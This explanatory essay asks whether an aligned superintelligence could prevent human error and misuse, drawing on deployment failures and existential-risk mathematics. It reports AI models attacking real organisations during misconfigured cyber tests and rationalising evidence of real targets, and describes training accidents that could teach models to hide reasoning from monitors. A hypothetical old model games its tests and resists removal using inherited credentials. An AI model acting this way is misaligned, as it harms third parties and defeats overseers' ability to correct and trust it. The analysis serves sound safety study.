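# Could an aligned superintelligence prevent human error and misuse?

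## What alignment settles and what it leaves open

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most research on its dangers concerns the risk that engineers might build one that pursues goals they never intended. AI alignment is the work of preventing that. Even if this work succeeds, people can still make grave mistakes, and some will still want to do harm, with far more powerful technology within reach than they have now. Researchers disagree about whether an aligned superintelligence could keep such mistakes and misuse from ending in catastrophe, partly because they use the same words for different things.

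The threshold for "superintelligence" varies between sources. A widely cited definition, paraphrased on IEEE's page on *hyper intelligence*, requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that only wins at chess does not qualify. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) but defines it as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, so its argument also applies to superintelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a lower threshold. It plans for AGI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to later work.

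As of late 2026, nobody has publicly shown a superintelligence, though AI systems already match or beat skilled people at much intellectual work and are improving fast. Many leading AI companies aim to build one within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). That petition calls for prohibiting the attempt until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still describes widespread concern that AI may pursue goals people didn't intend. An aligned superintelligence is therefore an assumption, and today's imperfectly aligned systems offer only analogies to it.

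The catastrophes in question are existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) sorts them by their relation to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching it, or survive and never reach it. It might also arrive in a dismal condition that nobody can repair (flawed realization), or arrive with good prospects and lose them afterwards (subsequent ruination). A dictator who permanently controlled an obedient superintelligence could bring about a flawed realization and leave billions of people alive. If an aligned superintelligence secured a good future for two centuries and somebody then wrecked it, that would be subsequent ruination.

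This definition depends heavily on permanence. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could still have most of human history ahead of them. A disaster can therefore be worse than any on record without being existential. The exact definition is still disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. The rough definition is enough for clear cases such as extinction or permanent tyranny.

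Bostrom also expects most existential risk in the foreseeable future to come from human activity. Humans have survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so these hazards are unlikely to cause human extinction in the next hundred. Humans have no such record of surviving technologies they haven't invented yet, and the intended and unintended consequences of technologies grow with their power.

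### Two kinds of aligned AI

"Alignment" has a loose sense and a narrow one. In the loose sense, an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so stopping a chatbot from inventing facts counts as alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes this sense alongside rival ones. The narrow sense concerns only the AI's motive. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

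Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to serve an employer. Such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that the employer would mind it. An assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the employer prefers them to oranges is still aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. A superintelligence would know a great deal, so it should make few such errors. But neither its knowledge nor its motive would fix what the person it serves wants. That person may want something terrible, or may want something harmless in itself because of a false belief about the world.

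The definition also leaves open who H is. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) finds the same gap in the standard description of the whole field. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fill it with the idea of an alignment target, the group whose goals the AI's goals match, such as the designers, the users or all of humanity. If the target is a small group, the AI gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside it. The target could instead include every being whose interests count morally, but someone would then have to work out what so large a group wants.

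An aligned AI could be instruction-following, meaning that it tries to do what the people in charge of it want, or value-aligned, meaning that it acts on good values of its own and may decline an order.

A dam operator might mean to schedule a full opening of the spillway gates for Thursday, when the valley below will be empty, but type Tuesday, when several thousand people will be camping there for a festival. A crude instruction-following AI would open the gates on Tuesday. A better one would follow the rule that Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, calls "do what I mean and check". It would work out what the operator probably meant, predict what the order would do, and ask before acting. Christiano's assistant also decides when to ask, by weighing the importance of the choice and its own confidence against the annoyance of the question.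 Such checks would catch most typing errors.

Now suppose the operator, tired and certain the festival is next week, dismisses the warning, confirms the order and forbids further questions. The instruction-following AI opens the gates, while the value-aligned AI keeps them shut and perhaps calls someone else at the dam.

An AI that served the operator's deeper wishes would also keep the gates shut, because the operator does not want to drown anyone. But developers who aim for instruction-following usually mean "want" more literally. Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, describes the target as "what this specific human says they want right now", and warns that the instructions may be foolish, accidentally catastrophic or deliberately malicious. Checking with the operator does not help against malice, because an operator who intends to flood the campsite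 will say yes.

The two kinds of AI also differ in how they respond when their target's goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static when an AI's goals match its target's current goals, even if the target later wants something else, and dynamic when the AI's goals change with the target's. An instruction-following AI is dynamic almost by definition. Its operators can easily correct it by changing their instructions, but they can also use it to carry out long, elaborate plans of misuse, because it will keep following a plan each time they revise it.

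Real systems can combine several alignment targets. According to Herd, developers in 2025 trained their models toward roughly four goals at once: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. Herd still expects instruction-following to be the main target for the first very capable systems. With that target, developers don't have to specify human values precisely, can correct a system that is going wrong, and stay in control, which they are likely to want anyway.

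### The risks that remain

Residual risk is the risk that human action will still cause a catastrophe once an aligned superintelligence exists. It comes in three kinds: unintended harm, harm intended by someone with authority over the AI, and harm intended by someone without that authority.

Honest error is harm that nobody intended. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a firm that supplies control software to most of the world's power grids sends out the wrong version. The grids install it overnight, causing a blackout that lasts until food and water run short. The superintelligence played no part in the release, and nobody consulted it.

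Misuse is harm that someone intends. That person may be an outsider, meaning anyone without authority over the AI, such as a customer, a thief, or someone who uses other tools instead of the superintelligence. For example, a member of a doomsday sect might pose as a vaccine researcher and get the AI's help with a lethal virus through a long series of requests that each seem innocent.

The people in charge can misuse the AI too. A president whose government owns the only superintelligence could order it to cancel the next election and run the police so well that no opposition could ever form again. No one would have to deceive the AI or break into it. If the AI's alignment consists in following instructions, it would still be aligned while carrying out these orders.

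Some of these words have other meanings in the technical literature. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing an AI to cause harm against its developer's intent, which excludes a developer who turns the AI on the public. Their "mistakes" are made by the AI, whereas honest errors are made by people. In their example, an AI that runs a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. Shah and colleagues also recognise structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems and that could not have been prevented by changing only one of them. The three kinds of residual risk do not include a separate category for these. A war that two governments blunder into would count as honest error if neither wanted it, and as misuse if one of them did.

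The line between outsiders and people in charge can also shift. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish misuse by users, who must persuade an AI or get around its safeguards, from misuse by designers, who can build or retrain it to do what they want. An outsider who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can do nearly everything its designers can.

Harm from a misaligned AI is not part of residual risk, since the question assumes that alignment has succeeded. The one exception is a misaligned AI that people build by mistake when an aligned superintelligence already exists and might have stopped them. For example, some years after the first aligned superintelligence, a rival laboratory might train another in haste, get its goals wrong and lose control of it. The resulting harm counts because it comes from an honest human error. The aligned AI's own mistakes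 count only where they let a human error or crime go through.

### What the answer depends on

How much an aligned superintelligence could reduce the risk of human error and misuse depends on how many superintelligences exist, who commands them, what they are free to do, and whether attack or defence is easier. Alignment does not settle any of these, except that a fully value-aligned AI may have no commander.

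There could be one superintelligence, a handful or thousands. If there is one, the outcome depends on the people or values guiding it. Several under different commanders could each be perfectly aligned and still work against one another, as loyal soldiers in opposing armies do. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, compares a world with a few superintelligences to the nuclear standoff, which humanity has so far survived with nine participants.

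A company, a government or an international committee might command the AI. Herd's 2025 essay lists practical questions that any of them would face, such as how the AI can verify that an order really comes from its commander, and what it should do when the commander dies or committee members disagree. These questions matter a great deal for an instruction-following AI because a new commander can change everything it does overnight.

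What a superintelligence is permitted to do is separate from whether it is aligned and what it is able to do. If it is only allowed to answer questions, it can warn the grid engineer if the engineer asks, but it cannot halt the release. If it had authority to review every release, it could halt this one, but that authority would not help against the sect's laboratory unless it could also watch laboratories. Without the power to act, even a value-aligned AI can do little about the president's plan beyond refusing to take part.

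Attack is easier than defence when, between opponents with equally good AI, causing a disaster takes fewer resources than preventing one. The balance may differ between fields. A defender might repair a software flaw within hours but need months to vaccinate a population. This balance can also outweigh the other three facts. Herd's fear of a world with many superintelligences rests on the assumption that whoever strikes first will probably win. If defenders had the advantage, the same number of superintelligences under the same commanders would be much less alarming.

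## How a mistaken software deployment happens

Deploying software means putting a new or changed version into use. The hypothetical engineer who sent the wrong version to the world's power grids made a single slip, but a real release goes through several steps, and usually more than one has to fail before a mistake does serious damage. How likely an aligned superintelligence is to help depends on which steps fail, and above all on whether the failure affects the AI itself.

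Suppose the grid engineer's firm wants its software to disconnect overloaded power lines sooner. An engineer changes the code. The change may contain a mistake, or it may be correct in itself but conflict with old code that everyone has forgotten. A second engineer then reviews the change. Reviewers mostly read the code that changed, so they can miss such a conflict, and a busy reviewer may approve the change without reading it. Next, the firm tests the software on sample inputs. Testing reveals only the faults that the sample inputs trigger, and a test grid with forty substations may never produce the overloads that occur on a national grid.

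Somebody also has to configure the software by setting the values that control its behavior, such as the load at which a line disconnects or the version each machine should run. A wrong value can do as much damage as wrong code. The release then copies the software onto the machines, and someone can pick the wrong file, miss a machine, or send a faulty version everywhere at once. The firm monitors the result, but it may have no alarm for this particular fault, or so many alarms that staff ignore them. If something goes wrong, the firm usually reverses the change, often by reinstalling the previous version. That fails if the machines are too broken to accept it or if the previous version is also faulty, and it can't restore a transformer that has already burnt out.

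### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares when a faulty deployment cost it more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges, had a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

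In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated the old function. From 27 July Knight copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages over several days, but a technician missed one server. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission. Copying the code in stages didn't reveal it either, because the exchange's programme didn't open until 1 August.

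From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly while the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to anything that could halt the router. Its engineers then tried to reverse the deployment by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which left Power Peg active on those as well and made the problem worse.

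A written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the event, according to the SEC. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without broadly considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It eventually paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

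Knight's mistake mostly hurt Knight, but an update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's program, which it calls a sensor, watches for attacks while running inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the entire machine.

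CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template the company added in February 2024 to detect a new class of attack. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because every detection rule built on the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to look up the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there, so they did not catch the mismatch. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in field 21. The sensor read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

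A separate program, the Content Validator, had checked the new rule before release. It was written to expect 21 inputs from the sensor, as the definition stated, and it passed the rule. CrowdStrike treated such rules as configuration data, and didn't test each new one in the part of the sensor that would interpret it or release them in stages. Speed mattered because the rules let customers' machines recognise new attacks, and a delay leaves those machines exposed. About 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they don't use the faulty file, according to *Technical Details*, CrowdStrike's first technical note on the failure.

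### Two mistakes in AI development

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes their method, which builds a model of human judgement by asking people questions, then uses that model to supply the reward in training. Training maximised r − βD, where r is the reward, D measures how far the language model's writing has drifted from that of the original GPT-2, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without the penalty, a model can drift into gibberish that scores well.

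OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed a model's training overnight. Someone had reorganised the code and flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drift. Most likely, the first flip turned the whole expression into −r + βD, which rewards drift, and the second turned it into −r − βD. The model therefore sought the worst possible ratings while still writing natural English. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after the training had finished. OpenAI suggested letting any rater halt a training run that had gone wrong, as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the assembly line.

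The most recent case combines a human mistake with bad conduct by AI. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computers while being tested on their hacking skills. Each test should have run in a sealed simulation, and the instructions told the model that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

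The human error was that configuration and the failure to notice it sooner. An earlier account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and the outside partner that built the tests. Checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have exposed the problem sooner. The first of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic found none of them until a review in late July, which it began after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. That review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed one of the four, which came to light only after further checks in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

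An open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions had told the models that everything was simulated. By September it instead blamed biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. When researchers reran the most worrying case from various points with clearer signs that the target was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

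A separate incident supports this division of blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave one of the same models internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too, even though nothing had been misconfigured.

If alignment has succeeded, only the human error in this case is still relevant. A well-aligned model in the same misconfigured test would probably have noticed the open connection, stopped and told someone. Anthropic also believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended.

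### Errors that spare the aligned AI and errors that strike it

If Knight had had an aligned superintelligence with permission to read internal email that August morning, it would have understood the 97 messages well before the market opened. If an engineer had consulted it at 9:40, it could have warned against removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. The fault was in an order router and would not have affected the AI, so the AI would still have been available to help. How much it helped would have depended on what Knight allowed it to do and how quickly the losses mounted.

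The GPT-2 bug made the AI itself go wrong. Developers who made the same mistake while further training an aligned superintelligence could lose the system they would want to ask about it. An error can also alter the AI less drastically, for example through a wrong entry in the list of people whose orders it obeys. Other errors can replace the AI with a different model, or leave it intact but disconnected, as when an expired security certificate locks it out of the machines it protects. Disconnection puts nothing hostile in the AI's place, but it leaves everyone without the AI's help until somebody restores the link.

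Whether an aligned AI could help after a faulty update depends on where the AI runs. CrowdStrike's update crashed Windows computers that its sensor was meant to protect. An AI that ran on those computers, or could reach the outside world only through them, would have been unavailable when people needed it. An AI on Linux servers would have kept running and could have started on the repair.

The misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests is harder to classify. It made the models' instructions false without changing the models or cutting them off. An aligned AI given false instructions still means well and is available, but it may act on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. A superintelligence should be much harder to mislead than those models, especially when the evidence of the truth is all around it.

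Suppose a company runs an aligned superintelligence that, among other duties, reviews software releases for power grids. The company's archive still holds an equally capable version from eight months earlier, before the alignment work succeeded. While moving the service to new machines, an operator swaps two digits in a version number and deploys the old, unaligned model.

The operator has changed no code, so a reviewer sees only a plausible version number. The routine tests check whether the model answers quickly and correctly, and the old model does. It might also recognise the tests and behave well until they are over. The release then goes to every machine, replacing the superintelligence that the company had come to rely on to spot anything odd. An engineer who asks the AI whether the move went smoothly will get an answer from the old model. Reversal might be easy in the first minute.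 After that, the old model may prevent its own removal by using the passwords and permissions that the company gave to the aligned one.

This error clearly affects the aligned AI itself, but the AI was running normally until the switch and could have compared the version number with the plan. An aligned AI can therefore help prevent either sort of error, though it may no longer be there to help repair this one. Prevention requires the company to let the AI review changes to itself. If the AI only follows instructions, prevention also requires an operator who listens, unlike the one at the dam who dismissed the warning and confirmed the order.

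The outcome also changes if the old model reaches only one server in eight, as at Knight. The other seven still run aligned copies, which can help the company deal with the dangerous fault if they have the authority to cut off the eighth. They might still act too late if a single hostile copy can do great damage within minutes. An error of this kind is therefore recoverable when it leaves a working copy of the aligned AI with the permission and time to act.

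Knight's loss resembles the invented case in other ways. Power Peg was also an old version that nobody had deleted. A setting whose meaning had changed reactivated it, without the counter that had once limited it. The attempt to reverse the deployment then spread it to more machines. Similarly, a company that restores an earlier version of its AI during an emergency could bring back one that was not yet safe.

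### Whether careful developers would still make such errors

People who had managed to align a superintelligence would presumably be more careful than Knight was. Users of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, debated how much this care would help in the *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020). One participant had read about the GPT-2 bug and feared that a flipped sign could make a powerful AI pursue the opposite of human values. The writer Gwern described how something similar could happen after launch. A programmer changes the meaning of a yes-or-no flag in a database without updating every program that reads it, and a system that is still learning begins to work against its own target. Knight's reused flag caused its loss in much the same way.

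The participant who had raised the fear then argued against part of it, saying that anyone able to build an aligned AI would be extremely careful, check it intensively, and have people watching it around the clock. The participant added that a reversed goal is about the most conspicuous fault a system can have, and most bugs that survive testing are subtler. The GPT-2 researchers had slept through their training run, and the participant took this as a sign that they could have been more careful. Another user thought that a flipped sign would in most places stop the AI from working or make it pursue something arbitrary, which could still kill everyone. This user expected developers to pay special attention to the few places where a flip could reverse the AI's goals, and added that developers who need to change an AI after switching it on have "already lost".

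One commenter replied that such precautions are common and still fail: "Many entities have sanity-checking tools. They fail." The commenter said the same of careful developers and automated tests. Each safeguard fails some of the time, so occasionally they will all fail together. Mistakes in configuration and updates cause a large share of major failures at cloud providers, and they happen while a system is in operation, which is most of its life. If a large enough cluster trained the AI quickly, somebody could commit a bad change, take a short break, and come back to find the damage done. Another commenter doubted that developers would pause training at night, because computing time is too expensive to waste.

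Safeguards are more likely to fail together when they fail for the same reason. If three checks each miss one faulty release in a hundred, and their failures are unrelated, one faulty release in a million gets past all three. That can rise to nearly one in a hundred if the checks tend to miss the same faults. CrowdStrike had several layers of checks, but none tested a rule that needed a real value in the 21st field.

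Another discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, tried to estimate the risk of a bug causing outcomes worse than extinction. One commenter estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed, because people would see the problem early and switch the system off, as OpenAI had done. A critic replied that such a bug had already occurred at a major AI company, and that greater care in future might reduce the odds only about tenfold.

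The commenter's example is weaker than it sounds, because by OpenAI's account nobody noticed until the run was over. The estimate also covers only a system that starts out knowing nothing. The commenter thought the bug was more plausible in an AI that already knew a great deal and then received a new goal, but doubted that developers would build AI that way. An aligned superintelligence undergoing further training would at least start with that knowledge, and developers will probably make changes after launch. One of the main reasons Herd expects them to choose instruction-following is that it lets them correct the AI.

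More recent mistakes at leading laboratories suggest that expertise doesn't prevent repeated errors in training. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Rewarding or punishing a model for what it writes there could teach it to hide those intentions, so developers try not to let the reasoning affect the reward. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of these chains of thought to the reward system. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier error had exposed a smaller number in one of those models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading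 CoT during RL"*, OpenAI later found the same kind of accident in its own past training runs by building an automatic detector to check them.

These errors partly support the careful-developer argument, because a model that suddenly writes nothing but obscenities is easy to spot, and later developers would be more likely to have someone watching when it happened. But after the chain-of-thought errors, the models still seemed to work as before. A mistake that slightly weakened a superintelligence's alignment, or made the system slightly harder to monitor, could likewise last through several versions.

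## What it means to close a risk

Closing a risk means lowering it enough, and for long enough, that the total risk over all future time stays small. This is a much higher standard than making the next few decades safe. An aligned superintelligence could stop every dangerous mistake and plot for a hundred years and then miss one the next year.

### Why a low yearly risk is not enough

If the risk of an existential catastrophe is r every year, and each year's risk is independent of the others, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − r)^T. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Halving the risk only doubles the time it takes for the chance of survival to fall to each of these levels.

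A much higher risk can be safer in the long run if it keeps falling. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The first decade adds ten times 1%, or 0.1, to the total hazard, which is the sum of all the yearly risks. The second decade adds 0.05, the third 0.025, and so on, so the total never exceeds 0.2. When the yearly risks are small, the chance of survival is about e^(−total), which here is 82%, however long humanity lasts. (If the risk falls smoothly instead of in ten-year steps, the total is about 0.14 and the chance about 87%.)

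The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it is 1% a year in the first decade, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the total hazard grows without limit. Humanity then has a 60% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 15% chance of surviving a billion, and the chance keeps falling towards zero.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal "existential security", which *The Precipice* (2020) describes as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The essay *What is existential security* quotes Ord's example. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares the total risk over time to a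 budget that all future generations have to share.

"Never" here means until some outside limit, such as the death of the last stars. According to the essay, such a limit probably exists, so a constant risk could also be acceptable if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years. An aligned superintelligence could therefore close a risk by continually reducing it, or by reducing it once to almost nothing and keeping it there. Existential security requires this for all existential risks combined, so closing the risk of misuse would not be enough if honest errors remained as dangerous as before.

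### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, if nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. It defines a step risk as one that comes from moving to a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. It's usually better to reduce a state risk sooner, but delaying a step may make it either safer or more dangerous.

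EA Forum links state risks mainly with nature and step risks mainly with human activity, and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Building the first superintelligence does look like a step, and assuming that alignment has succeeded means assuming that humanity has already taken that step safely. But much of the remaining risk is a state risk. As long as people know how to make a lethal virus, somebody may release one in any given year.

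The risk from repeated steps adds up in the same way. Suppose a company upgrades its superintelligence ten times a year, and each upgrade has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps because an operator deploys an old, unaligned version. The risk is then about 0.1% a year, which again gives a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years. The company could make each upgrade safer or upgrade less often. Ord also suggests that humanity may one day reach a technological ceiling and stop introducing new technologies. The upgrades might end at that point, but the virus would still be just as easy to make.

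### Thorstad's objection

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall very low if people survive the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, objects that they rely heavily on this fall but give little reason to expect it.

Thorstad begins with a simple model in which each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, which is close to several published estimates, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. A safeguard that cut the 20% risk by nine tenths in every future century would raise the value from four centuries to 49, but the remaining 2% risk would still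 lead to extinction within about fifty centuries on average.

The future is worth far more if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, the reduction is worth 160 centuries when the later risk is 0.01% per century, but only 1.6 centuries when the later risk is 1%. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the reduction is worth a tenth of a century in either case, because humanity is so unlikely to reach the safe period.

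According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's later paper on the mathematics of existential risk, humanity would have to keep that risk to about one or two in a million per century to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years. Many estimates of the risk this century are about 100,000 times higher.

Those estimates are high because people have invented technologies of great destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why, and Thorstad considers three explanations.

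One proposed reason existential risk would fall sharply is that humanity will grow wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped and Ord still does. Thorstad finds this too vague to support so large a fall. Another proposed reason is that people will settle other planets. Settlements would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000. An engineered plague could travel to Mars with the colonists. Settlements many light years apart would have years of warning, but we are millennia from building them.

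The third explanation comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As a society gets richer, more consumption adds less to people's lives and survival matters more to them, so the society should move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, risk then falls exponentially. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils but doubts that the conditions hold. The model treats consumption as the source of risk, but the most feared dangers come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others. A comment under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post on an earlier version of the argument, attributes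 the model's result mainly to its assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

Ord replies to such worries that people don't have to start again each century. A good institution, or a better understanding of the dangers, can lower the risk in many centuries at once, so the risk could keep falling even if effort stayed constant. There may also be only a limited number of new dangers to discover. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the risk would fall by anything like 100,000-fold.

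Superintelligence might achieve what these mechanisms could not. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting a single entity able to manage the risks in control of civilization, but he does not evaluate the idea. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that an aligned superintelligence could close these risks. But anyone who makes that claim has to explain what would keep the risk low in the hundredth century as well as the first. They might answer that even a modest chance of lasting safety justifies a great effort, because so much is at stake. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't make success more likely.

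### A guard that is down one day a year

Suppose a million people could each cause an existential catastrophe, and each has a one in 100 million chance of doing so in any given year. The total risk would be about 1% a year, and humanity would have roughly even odds of lasting 69 years.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a similar model. It multiplies the number of people who could end civilization by the chance that each does so in a given year. Civilization's expected lifetime is then less than one divided by the result. For the million people, that limit is 100 years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the model to the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one in a million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilization,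 civilization's median lifespan would be 3.8 years. That probability is only an assumption, and most geneticists probably couldn't build such a plague. If building one took so much money that only 2,755 organisations or people could try, the median would be 251 years.

A guard that stops 99.9% of attempts, perhaps a superintelligence, would reduce the risk for the million people from 1% a year to 0.001%. If the guard were also down for one day a year, for maintenance or because something had broken, one attempt in 365 would meet no resistance. This would add about 0.0027%, bringing the total to about 0.0037%. Nearly three quarters of the remaining risk would come from that day.

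If A is the yearly risk without the guard, m the share of attempts that a working guard misses, and d the share of time it's down, the yearly risk with the guard is A × [(1 − d)m + d]. Lowering the miss rate would make little difference here. Even a guard that missed only one attempt in a million would leave the total at about 0.0027%, because d would be unchanged. For downtime to add no more risk than a 0.1% miss rate does, the guard must be down for less than nine hours a year.

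This calculation assumes that an attempt is no more likely on the day the guard is down than on any other. That is roughly right for some honest errors, since an engineer who sends out the wrong file doesn't time the mistake to an outage, but it is a poor assumption for attackers. If all of them can recognise the outage and wait for it, the guard stops nobody, and the risk goes back to 1% a year. Even if only one attacker in a hundred waits, the total risk is almost four times the calculated figure.

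| Situation | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, or all attackers wait for the outage | 1% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |
| Guard always working | 0.001% | 99% | 90% |
| Guard down one day a year, attempts at random | 0.0037% | 96% | 69% |
| Guard down one day a year, 1% of attackers wait | 0.0137% | 87% | 25% |

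Attackers can wait for an outage that happens on the same date every year, but they can't plan for one that comes without warning and ends within hours, unless they can cause it themselves. They also need time to prepare. If making a virus takes months, a working guard has months to notice, and a one-day outage may help only attackers whose preparations already looked innocent.

Honest errors can cluster around outages too. An update like CrowdStrike's might disable the guard and damage the systems it protects at the same time. People also make more mistakes during a war, when the guard is most likely to lose power. The 0.1% of attempts that get past a working guard may not be random either. If they all exploit the same weakness, anyone who learns about it can get through every time.

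None of the situations in the table closes the risk, because the yearly risk stays constant in each. If the yearly risk started at 0.0037% and the guard's failure rate halved every decade, humanity would have a 99.9% chance of never suffering this kind of catastrophe. But the number of people able to cause a catastrophe would probably change too. If technology spread the ability from a million people to a hundred million, the guard would have to become a hundred times more reliable to keep the risk the same.

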